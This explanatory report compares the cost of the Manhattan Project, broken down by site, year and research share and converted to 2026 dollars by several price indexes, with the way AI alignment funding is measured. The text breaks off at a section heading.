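# Comparing Manhattan Project spending with AI alignment funding

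## What is being compared, and what makes two budgets comparable?

The Manhattan Project was the United States' programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems reliably pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. People who want more money for alignment often compare its funding with the cost of the bomb, and some call for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety". The bomb programme cost about $2 billion at the time. How that compares with an alignment budget depends on which year's dollars one uses, how many years one adds up, whether the money was spent or only promised, and what kind of work it funded.

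American work on the bomb began in university laboratories, and small federal grants followed from 1940. The Army took charge in 1942. Its Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District that August, and Leslie Groves, an Army officer, took command of the project in September. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy, describes three main sites. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium by raising its proportion of uranium-235, the rare form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, the project's other bomb fuel. At Los Alamos, New Mexico, physicists under J. Robert Oppenheimer designed and built the bombs. They tested a plutonium device in July 1945, and in August American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. The project employed about 130,000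 people at its peak. The Atomic Energy Commission took over its work on 1 January 1947.

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute, uses GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, to explain alignment. GPT-3 could translate, but it did not follow instructions. It only continued the text it received, so a user who wanted the French for "apple" had to type a list of translated fruit and leave the last entry blank. Alignment techniques turned the same abilities into a product that did what its users asked. Work that gives a system new abilities is called capabilities work, and capabilities spending is money for making AI more powerful, including chips and data centres.

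AI safety is a wider field than alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) divides technical AI safety into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control of systems after release, and the resilience of society to failures and misuse. Alignment falls mainly under development. The paper leaves out policy research, which many funders count as safety work. The essay's companion piece, *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, describes how the term "safety" widened around 2015 to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, while many people now use it as shorthand for preventing human extinction. A budget for "AI safety" can therefore be several times the alignment budget inside it. The line between alignment and capabilities is also unclear, since training a chatbot to follow instructions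 is alignment research but also makes the chatbot easier to sell.

Companies, governments and philanthropies all pay for alignment, sometimes through the same fund. AI developers employ their own alignment researchers. The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute launched in 2025, combines money from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic with money from public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia and from philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists all the backers. This pooling makes double counting easy, because a pound that OpenAI gives to the fund could be counted once as company spending and again as part of a government programme.

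### Then-year dollars and constant dollars

The $2 billion is a sum in then-year dollars, meaning the amounts that the government paid in the prices of the day. DSCA, the Pentagon agency that handles arms sales to allies, uses the same term for dollar values that include a given year's inflation. Constant dollars restate such sums in the prices of one chosen year. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, describes the method in its budget glossary: divide the then-year value by a price index. To express the result in the prices of a particular year, multiply by that year's index:

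constant dollars = then-year dollars × (index in the chosen year ÷ index in the year of payment)

Suppose one university paid $100,000 for a laboratory when the price index stood at 20, and another paid $600,000 for a similar one when the index stood at 100. In the later year's prices, the older laboratory cost $100,000 × 100 ÷ 20 = $500,000. The newer one was therefore 20% more expensive after adjusting for inflation, although its unadjusted price was six times as high.

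Anyone who uses the formula has to choose a price index. The consumer price index (CPI) tracks what urban households pay for a basket of goods and services. The GDP deflator covers everything the economy produces, which arguably makes it a better match for a programme that bought concrete, piping and engineers' time. The programme ran from 1942 to 1946 and paid different prices each year, so strictly speaking each year's spending needs its own conversion. GAO's *Inflation Adjustments*, part of its guidance on cost estimates, makes correct conversion a condition of a reliable estimate.

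### A total and an annual rate

The usual cost figure for the Manhattan Project is a total for several years, while figures for AI alignment usually cover one year. People often compare them directly, but a total and an annual rate differ in roughly the way the federal debt and the federal deficit do. According to CBO, Congress's budget office, the deficit is a single year's shortfall, and the debt is largely the accumulation of past ones. Comparing one country's debt with another's deficit would not show which government was more extravagant.

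Suppose one foundation spends $60 million on malaria over six years, and another spends $20 million a year on tuberculosis. The malaria figure is three times as large, but it averages $10 million a year, half the tuberculosis programme's rate. If the malaria programme's yearly spending is $2 million, $4 million, $10 million, $24 million, $16 million and $4 million, however, it outspends the tuberculosis programme in its peak year. Average and peak spending are both fair measures, but here they lead to opposite conclusions.

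Spending on the Manhattan Project had a similar rise and fall. Groves had to build plants before they could operate, and he began closing some of them within weeks of Japan's surrender. Anyone who quotes an annual rate for the project should therefore say whether it is an average or a peak. Alternatively, the wartime total can be compared with total alignment spending over the same number of years. Fiscal and calendar years also differ. The US federal fiscal year now starts on 1 October, so a grant that an agency pays in November 2025 belongs to fiscal 2026.

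### Money committed and money spent

CBO separates three stages of federal spending. Budget authority is the money the law makes available to an agency. An obligation is a legally binding commitment, such as a signed contract. An outlay is the payment itself. Private funders have no standard terms like these, and "commitment" is especially ambiguous. GAO uses it for an internal reservation of funds before any contract exists, while in ordinary usage it covers any money a funder has promised or awarded but not yet spent.

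Suppose a charity awards $12 million to a four-year project in 2025 and pays out $3 million in each of the four years. A list of awards shows $12 million for 2025 and nothing afterwards, while a list of payments shows $3 million every year. Both correctly total $12 million, but someone who takes the 2025 figure from the awards and the later figures from the payments gets $21 million.

These mistakes are easy to make with alignment funding. In February 2026 the UK government, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, announced new pledges to the Alignment Project, stated the sum now "available", and reported grants to the first 60 projects. UK AISI called the same sum "total support" in its own announcement of the grants, and describes it on the fund's website as already awarded. None of these terms means that researchers have spent the money.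 Some of the support is also computing time rather than cash, and its value in pounds depends on whose prices are used.

Gosling's figure for the Manhattan Project, by contrast, is money that Groves and his staff had actually spent. Comparing it with pledges overstates alignment funding if some of the pledged money never turns into work. Commitments can also understate eventual spending. The plan that President Roosevelt approved in December 1942 itemised only a fraction of the bomb's final cost.

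### Research and production

The Manhattan Project involved both research, or finding out how to do something, and production, or doing it in quantity. The chemist Glenn Seaborg and his team were doing research when they isolated a microscopic sample of pure plutonium in August 1942. To supply a bomb, engineers had to scale up the laboratory procedure on the order of a billionfold, and they did so at Hanford in concrete buildings 800 feet long. Most of the work there was production. Gosling dates the change in the character of the whole effort to the Army's arrival in 1942, after which scientists had "a supporting role in the construction enterprise".

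Including production costs can change which of two budgets is larger. A hypothetical drug company spends $5 million on discovering a vaccine and $95 million on a factory to make it, while its rival spends $10 million, all on discovery. The first company has ten times the total budget but half the research budget. Only the research budgets matter if the question is which company is doing more science.

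The two categories are hard to separate, more so for the bomb than for most projects. To save time, Groves built full-size uranium plants without first building the usual pilot plants. When the first electromagnetic separation unit started up at Oak Ridge in late 1943, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed and magnet coils shorted out, and Groves had to shut it down. Some of the construction spending therefore paid for finding out what worked, but the project's accounts do not show how much.

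Alignment work is almost entirely research, and it produces methods, tests and published results. The closest AI equivalent to Oak Ridge or Hanford is the data centre, and most spending on data centres counts as capabilities. Alignment researchers need computing power for their experiments, sometimes a lot, but they don't run industrial production.

### Three questions behind the comparison

Someone who cites the Manhattan Project may want to know whether society could afford to spend more on alignment, whether the field is neglected, or whether more money would solve the problem. Each question needs a different calculation, and answering yes to one does not answer the others.

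The natural measure of affordability is a share of GDP, meaning a year's spending divided by the economy's output in the same year. CBO uses percentages of GDP to compare deficits and debt over time because a larger economy can carry a larger sum. Suppose a country with an output of $1,000 million once spent $4 million, or 0.4 per cent of output, on a project in one year. Since then prices have risen tenfold and output has risen twentyfold, to $20,000 million. Adjusted for prices, the same purchase would cost $40 million today, while an equal effort, meaning the same share of output, would cost $80 million.

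Even a share of GDP measures only money. Economists prefer to consider opportunity cost, the value of everything people give up to get something, which GAO notes may differ from the cash spent. The magnets at Oak Ridge needed so much copper, which was scarce during the war, that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was using a seventh of the nation's electricity. What a present-day equivalent would displace and whether voters would accept it in peacetime are separate questions.

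Comparing alignment funding with the Manhattan Project shows very little about whether alignment is neglected today. It is more useful to compare alignment spending with capabilities spending in the same year, which requires no inflation adjustment, or with the amount of good research that goes unfunded. Casper and Mindermann make the first of these comparisons when they write that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. A lopsided ratio suggests neglect but doesn't prove it, because adequate safety work may cost less than capabilities work, just as good brakes can cost less than an engine.

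Whether more money would solve the problem depends on how much research capacity it adds and how far that capacity moves the work towards a solution, so the calculation has to estimate both. Research capacity is the amount of useful research a field can do in a given period with its people, equipment, computing power and access to AI models. How much a given sum adds depends on what it buys. If ten biologists share one microscope, hiring ten more will not double their output, but buying a second microscope might.

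An alignment budget based on the cost of the atomic bomb assumes that alignment resembles a problem with a known target and a decisive test. By the spring of 1942, in Gosling's account, the bomb effort had "a clear goal, plenty of money, but too little time". The British had already estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and a test in the desert could show whether it worked. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, nobody knows how aligned an AI system has to be, and telling whether a given system is aligned may be harder than aligning it. Money can pay people to work on both of these problems.

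## What did the Manhattan Project cost, and what did the money pay for?

Most published figures for the cost of the Manhattan Project come from an appendix to Hewlett and Anderson's *The New World* (1962), the official history of the project and of the founding of the Atomic Energy Commission. Richard Hewlett was the Commission's chief historian and could read classified files, though by his own account Commission officials could change what he wrote. The appendix has one table of spending by site and another by month. Brookings, a Washington research institute, reproduced the site totals in a study of what American nuclear weapons have cost since 1940. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), by the historian Wellerstein, added the book's split between "plant" and "operations". Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, posted the monthly table in a comment under Wellerstein's *How many people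 worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). The monthly figures in Norris's copy add up exactly to the annual totals and the grand total, so a copying error is unlikely.

### The two totals

The site table totals $1,889.6 million through the end of 1945. The monthly table totals $2,191.5 million through December 31, 1946, the day before the Commission took over from the Army. People quote both totals as "the cost of the Manhattan Project", usually rounding the first to $1.9 or $2 billion and the second to $2.2 billion.

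Spending during 1946 accounts for $281.0 million of the $301.9 million gap. The other $20.8 million is a discrepancy between the two tables. The monthly figures through the end of 1945 add up to $1,910.4 million, about 1% more than the site table's total for the same date. The discrepancy is within about $1,000 of one entry in the site table, $20.810 million of plant costs for raw materials. Someone may have counted that entry twice, or the match may be chance. The discrepancy is too small to affect a comparison with alignment funding.

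Monthly spending through the end of August 1945, the month the United States dropped the bombs, adds up to $1,754.6 million, which is less than either total. Gosling writes that Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion "by the end of the war", but they reached that sum only at the end of 1946, so Gosling's figure overstates wartime spending by about a quarter. The $1.89 billion total is more useful for working out what the money bought, because only that total is broken down by site.

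### Spending by year

| Year | Spending ($ million) | Share of total | Highest month ($ million) | Running total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 (from August) | 16.1 | 1% | August, 15.0 | 16.1 |
| 1943 | 344.6 | 16% | November, 68.0 | 360.7 |
| 1944 | 939.4 | 43% | August, 111.4 | 1,300.1 |
| 1945 | 610.3 | 28% | May, 69.1 | 1,910.4 |
| 1946 | 281.0 | 13% | November, 54.0 | 2,191.5 |

Almost all of the 1942 figure is a single transfer of $15 million to the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency that ran the bomb research before the Army took over. The Manhattan Engineer District spent only $1.1 million on everything else that year, less than it spent each day in its busiest month two years later.

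The project spent an average of $438 million a year over the five calendar years, less than half of what it spent in 1944, the peak year. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress, gives 1946 as the peak in a table note, but 1946 ranks fourth of the five years in the accounts it cites.

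Spending peaked in August 1944, two months after employment did, when nobody knew whether the project would produce a weapon before the war ended. In Gosling's account of that summer, the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge was breaking down, engineers still could not make a suitable barrier for the gaseous diffusion plant, and Hanford did not have enough uranium fuel for its reactors. Even with enough material, Los Alamos might not have been able to design a working bomb.

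### Spending by site

The table combines the site totals with the plant and operations columns. Amounts are in millions of then-year dollars and cover spending up to 31 December 1945.

| Site or purpose | Total | Share of project | Plant | Operations | Plant as share of line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oak Ridge, all** | **1,188.4** | **63%** | **882.7** | **305.7** | **74%** |
| K-25, gaseous diffusion | 512.2 | 27% | 458.3 | 53.9 | 89% |
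| Y-12, electromagnetic separation | 477.6 | 25% | 300.6 | 177.0 | 63% |
| Headquarters and central utilities | 156.0 | 8% | 101.2 | 54.8 | 65% |
| Clinton Laboratories | 26.9 | 1% | 11.9 | 15.0 | 44% |
| S-50, thermal diffusion | 15.7 | 1% | 10.6 | 5.1 | 68% |
| **Hanford** | **390.1** | **21%** | **339.7** | **50.4** | **87%** |
| **Special operating materials** | **103.4** | **5%** | **20.8** | **82.6** | **20%** |
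| **Los Alamos** | **74.1** | **4%** | **37.2** | **36.9** | **50%** |
| **Research and development** | **69.7** | **4%** | **63.3** | **6.4** | **91%** |
| **Government overhead** | **37.3** | **2%** | **22.6** | **14.7** | **61%** |
| **Heavy water plants** | **26.8** | **1%** | **15.8** | **11.0** | **59%** |
| **Total** | **1,889.6** | **100%** | **1,382.0** | **507.6** | **73%** |

K-25, Y-12 and S-50 each enriched uranium by a different physical method. K-25 pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers that let the lighter uranium-235 through slightly faster. Y-12 used magnets to bend beams of charged uranium atoms, which separated the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. S-50 used a temperature difference across a liquid. Together the three cost $1,005 million, more than half of the project's total. "Special operating materials" were mostly uranium, along with highly refined graphite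 and fluorine.

Oak Ridge and Hanford together accounted for 84% of the spending. That includes Clinton Laboratories, a research site, but not the raw materials for the plants. Wellerstein's figure of "some 80%" for producing fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, is a fair summary. Counting only the three enrichment plants and Hanford gives 74%. Adding utilities, raw materials and heavy water raises that to 89%.

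Part of this money was spent because nobody knew which method would work. The heavy water plants, three in the United States and one in British Columbia, were a backup in case graphite failed to control the reactions at Hanford. Graphite worked, and the project made little use of heavy water during the war. If Groves had known in 1942 which route to fissile material was the quickest, he could presumably have built less.

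### Plant and operations

Hewlett and Anderson did not define "plant" and "operations". Wellerstein guesses that plant means construction and other one-off costs, including large initial purchases, while operations means day-to-day costs such as wages and electricity. The table mostly fits this guess. Plant makes up 89% of spending on K-25, an enormous building that was still unfinished in the summer of 1944. Y-12 started earlier and needed constant attention, and it accounts for more than a third of the project's operating costs. Spending on raw materials, which the factories used up, is mostly operations.

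Electricity was a large running cost at Oak Ridge. The site used about 0.9% of the nation's electricity, according to records that the physicist Cameron Reed found and Wellerstein cited. The popular claim that it used a seventh is probably far too high.

If Wellerstein's reading of the columns is right, 73% of the money went to creating a system for making bombs rather than running it. That also makes the cost of a single bomb hard to determine. Brookings divides spending up to August 1945 by the four devices the project had produced, one of which the Army never used, which comes to about $439 million each in then-year dollars. But the plants could keep producing, so a fifth bomb would have cost far less than the average. Nobody at the time tracked how much less, according to Wellerstein, and the surviving accounts make it very difficult to work out.

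Wellerstein argues from these figures that the bomb was more a project of industrial production than of scientific research, and that popular histories focus too much on Los Alamos. Oppenheimer made a similar point to Congress in 1945, saying he disliked that he and his colleagues pretended to have done the job with their own hands. Without scientists there would have been no bomb, he said, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein also cites Germany, which never came close to building the necessary industry, although its physicists were not very far off in their understanding, despite making some mistakes and lagging behind on several points.

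Secrecy encouraged the popular version. The physics was the easiest part to declassify, so the official 1945 account, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, emphasized it. Censorship kept out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the plants.

However, a site's share of the spending is a poor measure of its importance. Los Alamos received 4% of the money, but without a bomb design the output of the other sites would have been useless as a weapon. The site table shows where the dollars went, but the project needed both the cheap part and the expensive part, as Oppenheimer's remark illustrates.

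### How much of it was research?

Alignment work is almost all research, so the research part of the Manhattan Project is arguably a better comparison than the whole project. Three lines in the site table are mainly research: Los Alamos, "research and development", and Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge. The "research and development" line probably covers much of the work in university laboratories. Clinton Laboratories had a small reactor that served as a pilot plant for Hanford.

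74.1 + 69.7 + 26.9 = $170.7 million

170.7 ÷ 1,889.6 = 9.0%

That averages about $50 million a year, in the money of the time, over the 41 months from August 1942 to December 1945. Spending must have varied from year to year, but the peak-year figure for research probably can't be recovered because, according to Brookings, the cost of each facility in each year is "apparently unknown".

The 9% figure for research is rough and could be too high or too low. It may be too high because some of the spending at Los Alamos wasn't for research. The Army built a laboratory and a town on an isolated mesa, and the staff made and assembled the bombs as well as designing them. Half of the Los Alamos spending was on plant. Without the plant costs at Los Alamos and Clinton Laboratories, the research total falls to $121.6 million, or 6.4%. That is probably too low, since scientists need buildings and equipment,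 and a modern research budget would normally include them.

The accounts book 91% of the "research and development" line, or $63 million, as plant. That leaves only $6 million for the research itself, which is hard to believe when the District gave OSRD $15 million in 1942 alone. It seems more likely that the bookkeepers treated research as part of the one-off cost of creating the plants, much as a company might add the cost of developing a machine to the machine's value. If so, "plant" includes some research, and the 73% overstates the share of the project's spending that went to buildings and equipment.

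The 9% may also be too low, because it leaves out the development work that engineers did while building production plants such as K-25. In December 1942 the project was building a ten-stage pilot plant to test gaseous diffusion, and the committee in charge had already decided to start on a full plant of 4,600 units without waiting for it. More than a year and a half later, engineers still lacked a working barrier, and much of what they had learned in the meantime came from building K-25.

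Plant costs at Hanford and the three enrichment plants came to $1,109 million. If a tenth of that was really development, research would rise by $111 million to $282 million, or 15% of the project. The tenth is an assumption, used only to show how sensitive the estimate is. A range of perhaps 6% to 15% is easier to defend than 9% alone, and nothing in the accounts suggests that research was the larger part of the cost.

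The timing of the spending supports this. In mid-December 1942, the project's leaders wrote that the work had "until recently" been mainly research and that it was time to apply the principles in practice. Physicists in Chicago had just produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. By the end of that month, the Manhattan District had spent less than 1% of its eventual total. The full cost to that point was higher, because OSRD and its predecessor had paid for earlier research from their own budgets, but it was still small compared with later spending.

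### What the accounts do not include

The Army Air Forces paid separately for the aircraft that carried the bombs. Under a programme called Silverplate, they modified 46 B-29 bombers, trained the crews and supported the units on Tinian, the Pacific island from which the atomic missions flew. Brookings puts the cost at $76 million and leaves it out of the project's total. That figure is in 1996 dollars, so it can't be added directly to the $1.89 billion, which is in wartime dollars. At the rate Brookings uses for the rest of its table, $76 million converts to about $7 million in wartime dollars, or 0.4% of the project's cost.

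The Silverplate figure probably does not include the purchase of the aircraft. Wellerstein quotes a cost of about $640,000 per B-29 in the comments under his article on the price of the project. At that price, forty-six would cost $29 million, which would bring the omitted cost to around $36 million, still only 2% of the total. The air force built 3,970 B-29s for roughly $2.5 billion before development costs, so the bomber programme cost more than the Manhattan Project, which could use a delivery system the country was already paying for.

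The site table starts in 1942, so it omits the research of 1940 and 1941. It also excludes Britain and Canada's own spending and the clean-up of radioactive waste at Hanford, which came long after 1946. The wartime omissions are unlikely to change the total much. The clean-up is a large cost, but it covers waste from decades of plutonium production as well as from the wartime project.

### How far the cost outran the estimates

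In November 1941 a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reported that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million. This range is surprisingly narrow because, according to Gosling, the committee estimated that a bomb would need anywhere between two and 100 kilograms. The three enrichment plants eventually cost about ten times the committee's upper cost estimate.

The estimate that analysts quote most often, $148 million, covered 1942 to 1944. The project spent $1.3 billion over that period, about nine times the estimate. The Congressional Research Service compares the estimate with the final cost of $2.2 billion, which is about fifteen times as high but includes spending to the end of 1946. Comparing the same years is fairer, although it understates the planners' error because they also expected the project to take less time.

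A more detailed forecast followed within the year. In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, Bush and the Military Policy Committee (1942) put the cost of the whole programme at "of the order of" $400 million, but warned that too much was unknown for anyone to estimate the exact amount "even approximately". Vannevar Bush was the head of OSRD, and Groves sat on the committee with him. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office, Roosevelt approved $500 million later that month, but the committee's figure is better evidence of what the planners expected.

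They gave two reasons why their estimate had risen since June. First, physicists had concluded that an efficient bomb would need about 25 kilograms of material rather than 5 to 10, and producing these larger bombs steadily required larger plants. Second, the June figures had assumed that the project could soon cut its four production methods to one or two. By December it had dropped only one, and the committee thought it unsafe to drop another.

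The forecast listed the main plants separately, so comparing each estimate with the actual cost shows where the forecast went wrong. The comparison is approximate because the finished plants differed from the 1942 designs.

| Plant | Estimate, December 1942 ($ million) | Plant cost to end of 1945 ($ million) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25) | 150 | 458.3 | 3.1 |
| Reactors for plutonium (Hanford) | 100 | 339.7 | 3.4 |
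| Electromagnetic separation (Y-12) | 10 | 300.6 | 30 |
| Heavy water | 20 | 15.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 280 | 1,114.4 | 4.0 |

Y-12 stands out because its planned scale changed. The 1942 plan was for a small plant making 100 grams a day, mainly to give physicists material to measure. Engineers who reviewed the programme that autumn calculated that a full-scale plant would need at least 22,000 separation cells, which they considered impractical unless each cell could do about five times as much. Groves built it at a large scale anyway, and it became the second most expensive plant in the project. By contrast, the committee had already planned K-25 and Hanford at full scale, and they cost three times what it expected.

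Total spending passed $400 million in January 1944. None of the big plants had yet produced enough material for a bomb, and most of Congress did not know the project existed. The next month War Department officials told a few congressional leaders about it and received what the Congressional Research Service describes as essentially a "blank check". A peacetime programme that had used up its budget so early would probably have faced a public inquiry, which might have ended it.

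The project kept to its schedule much better than to its budget. The committee had thought there was a good chance that bomb production would begin by the middle of 1945, and the first test took place that July. Groves consistently paid more to save time. After the test, Oppenheimer suggested taking the uranium out of the bomb meant for Hiroshima and using it in several bombs of the more efficient plutonium design. This would have made much better use of the project's most expensive material, but Groves refused because it would have caused a delay.

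## What is that sum in today's dollars?

The Manhattan Project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. That is about $28 billion in today's dollars by the GDP deflator and $36 billion by the CPI. An index of factory pay would put it at roughly $70 billion. Each conversion multiplies the original sum by the index's value today and divides it by the same index's value at the time. Mixing the two price indexes would give a meaningless number because they have different base periods. The CPI is set to 100 for the average of 1982 to 1984, and the deflator is set to 100 for 2017.

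### The conversion, line by line

This example uses the CPI and treats the whole sum as 1944 money.

- CPI in 1944, average for the year: 17.6
- CPI in October 2026: 337.511
- 337.511 ÷ 17.6 = 19.18
- $1,889.6 million × 19.18 = about $36,240 million, or $36.2 billion

The 1944 value comes from a table published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Consumer Price Index 1913*. The October value comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026) and is not seasonally adjusted. The Bureau recommends the unadjusted index for contracts and pensions that rise with prices, because the Bureau revises the adjusted series for years afterwards.

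The GDP deflator was 8.890 in 1944, according to the annual table in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)*, and 131.783 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau's quarterly series, *Gross Domestic Product*. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 14.82, which puts the project's cost at $28.0 billion in first-quarter 2026 dollars. Newer values exist, since the Bureau has published GDP estimates up to the third quarter. The deflator rose 3.3% in the year to the first quarter, so adjusting to October prices would probably add about $0.6 billion.

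The wage conversion is much rougher. MeasuringWorth is a website where economic historians publish long price and wage series. According to its page *What was $50 from 1940 Worth Today?*, $50 in 1940 is worth $2,904 now when measured by production workers' pay, or 58 times as much. ("Now" seems to mean around the start of 2026, judging by the deflator value that the page's other results imply.) Applying 58 to money spent in 1944 would give $110 billion, which is too high because pay rose during the war. If we assume that hourly pay rose by half between 1940 and 1944, the multiplier falls to 38.7 and the project's cost to $73 billion. A rise of a third would give $82 billion, and a doubling $55 billion. Entering 1944 as the starting year in MeasuringWorth's calculator would give a firmer number.

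The table shows the sums most likely to be useful for comparison with alignment funding, converted using each of the three indexes. Converted amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Sum converted | Then-year dollars | GDP deflator, early 2026 | CPI, October 2026 | Production-worker pay (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending to the end of 1945 | $1,889.6 million | 28.0 | 36.2 | 73 |
| Spending to the end of 1946 | $2,191.5 million | 31.8 | 41.4 | 85 |
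| Peak year, 1944 | $939.4 million | 13.9 | 18.0 | 36 |
| Research lines, to the end of 1945 | $170.7 million | 2.5 | 3.3 | 7 |

The deflator and CPI figures for spending through the end of 1946 come from converting each year's spending separately. All other figures in the table treat the spending as 1944 dollars. The research row uses the 9% estimate. The wider range of 6% to 15% would give about $1.8 billion to $4.2 billion using the deflator.

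### What each index holds fixed

The CPI tracks the price of a roughly fixed basket of household purchases, and shelter makes up 35% of the index. The Army built houses for its workers, but it spent most of its money on things no household buys, such as diffusion barriers and giant magnets.

The deflator also includes machinery and construction. Since 1944 it has risen more slowly than the CPI, by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Over 82 years, that small difference has made the CPI result about 30% larger than the deflator result.

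A wage index shows what an employer would pay today for the same number of hours of work, whatever those hours produce. MeasuringWorth's series covers production workers, meaning blue-collar and hourly-paid workers in manufacturing. Officer and Williamson explain in *Annual Wages in the United States* that the series adds benefits to money earnings. Benefits were very small before the 1930s, but by the late twentieth century they had grown to nearly 25% of compensation, according to MeasuringWorth's *The Six Indexes Used by Measuring Worth*. Including them makes sense here because an employer has to pay for them.

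Price and wage indexes can diverge a lot. MeasuringWorth's *Defining Measures of Worth* gives the example of an accountant who earned $2,250 in 1931. Adjusted by the CPI, that salary comes to about $40,000 in 2021, when the median accountant earned $77,250. The $40,000 correctly measures what the 1931 salary could buy, but it is a poor estimate of what it costs to hire an accountant.

For a project that was mostly construction and factory labour, the choice is between the deflator and the wage index. MeasuringWorth recommends both for projects, a category that includes canals and wars, and does not offer the CPI for them. It calls the deflator result the "real cost" and the wage result the "labor cost".

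The deflator is better than the wage index for estimating what it would cost to build the same plants today. The wage index would be suitable only if a builder now needed as many hours of labour as Groves did. In most industries an hour of work produces far more than it did in 1944, which is much of the reason pay has risen faster than prices. The wage conversion is therefore probably too high for the project as a whole, although the deflator may be too low for any work that still takes as many hours as it did then. That work could include some of the research, because physicists' salaries have to compete with other salaries and better equipment does not necessarily make physicists much more productive.

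An exact conversion would need a separate price index for each kind of purchase, but the surviving figures split spending between plant and operations without separating wages from materials. The CPI is still useful, mainly because so many published comparisons use it.

### Does the base year matter?

Converting each year's spending with that year's deflator gives this result for the full $2.19 billion:

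| Year | Spending ($ million) | Deflator | Multiplier to early 2026 | Present dollars ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 16.1 | 8.304 | 15.87 | 0.3 |
| 1943 | 344.6 | 8.683 | 15.18 | 5.2 |
| 1944 | 939.4 | 8.890 | 14.82 | 13.9 |
| 1945 | 610.3 | 9.120 | 14.45 | 8.8 |
| 1946 | 281.0 | 10.296 | 12.80 | 3.6 |
| Total | 2,191.5 | | | 31.8 |

Treating the whole sum as money of a single year is quicker. It gives these results, in billions of present dollars:

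| Method | GDP deflator | CPI |
|---|---|---|
| Each year separately | 31.8 | 41.4 |
| All as 1944 money | 32.5 | 42.0 |
| All as 1945 money | 31.7 | 41.1 |
| All as 1946 money | 28.0 | 37.9 |

Choosing 1944 or 1945 as the starting year for the conversion changes the answer by at most 2%. Choosing 1946, the last year in the accounts, makes the deflator-based result 12% too low, because the deflator rose 13% between 1945 and 1946 and only an eighth of the money was spent at those higher prices.

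Brookings had no yearly figures for each site, so it converted the whole $1.89 billion as if it had all been spent in 1944, the peak year. For spending up to the end of 1945, this gives a result within about 0.3% of a year-by-year conversion based on the monthly accounts, on either index. The choice of index affects the result far more than the choice of year.

### Why published figures disagree

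Two Wikipedia articles about the Manhattan Project put its cost at "nearly" $2 billion, but they convert it to 2025 dollars differently. One uses a GDP price index and gets about $28 billion, while the other uses consumer prices and gets $37.3 billion. Treating the $2 billion as 1945 money and multiplying it by the ratio of the GDP index values, 128.986 ÷ 9.120, gives $28.3 billion, which matches the first figure. Neither article is mistaken, but the $9 billion difference is more than the cost of the entire Hanford site, which was under $6 billion by the GDP index.

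Two other often-quoted figures are in earlier years' dollars. Brookings converts the $1.89 billion to $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, and Wellerstein converts it to about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. The last column below uses the GDP deflator to convert all four published figures to early 2026 dollars.

| Published figure | Dollars of | Amount ($ billion) | Multiplier from wartime dollars | Moved to early 2026 ($ billion) |
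|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | 1996 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 41.7 |
| Wellerstein | 2012 | 30.1 | 15.9 | 42.5 |
| Wikipedia, GDP price index | 2025 | 28 | about 14 | 28.6 |
| Wikipedia, consumer prices | 2025 | 37.3 | about 19 | 38.1 |

The Brookings and Wellerstein figures differ by $8 billion, nearly all of it because Brookings uses 1996 dollars and Wellerstein uses 2012 dollars. Both figures are surprisingly high. Adjusted with the GDP deflator, the Brookings figure would be only $14.5 billion in 1996 dollars. The Brookings table states the base year but not the price index, which may have been one for military purchases.

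Wellerstein's $30 billion is probably too low for a conversion by factory pay. He says he used a "production line" labour deflator because most of the work was construction. That reasoning is sound, but his multiplier is hard to reconcile with MeasuringWorth's wage series. His is 16 for 1945 to 2012, and MeasuringWorth's is 58 for 1940 to about the start of 2026. For both to be right, pay would have had to rise 3.7-fold over 1940–45 and 2012–26 combined, while prices rose only about 1.8-fold. One possible explanation is that Wellerstein applied his index to Brookings's 1996 dollars instead of the wartime ones. Converting the Brookings total from 1996 to 2012 dollars with the GDP deflator gives $29.5 billion, within 2% of his figure.

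A converted figure also becomes outdated as prices rise. Wellerstein's $30 billion was current when he published it in 2013, but the deflator has risen 41% since 2012, so anyone who now repeats it as "today's dollars" is using prices from more than a decade ago. Repeating the Brookings figure this way is a larger error, because prices have almost doubled since 1996. Today the deflator happens to give a figure close to $30 billion, so a reader who checks Wellerstein's figure against a new conversion may conclude that it is still current.

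MeasuringWorth warns that its "today" results change often during the year and will not stay available, and it advises scholars to use its calculator with fixed years. A converted cost should be quoted with its dollar year and index. Updating the figure from the then-year sum is safer than inflating someone else's conversion, which may use an unstated index.

### The range used from here on

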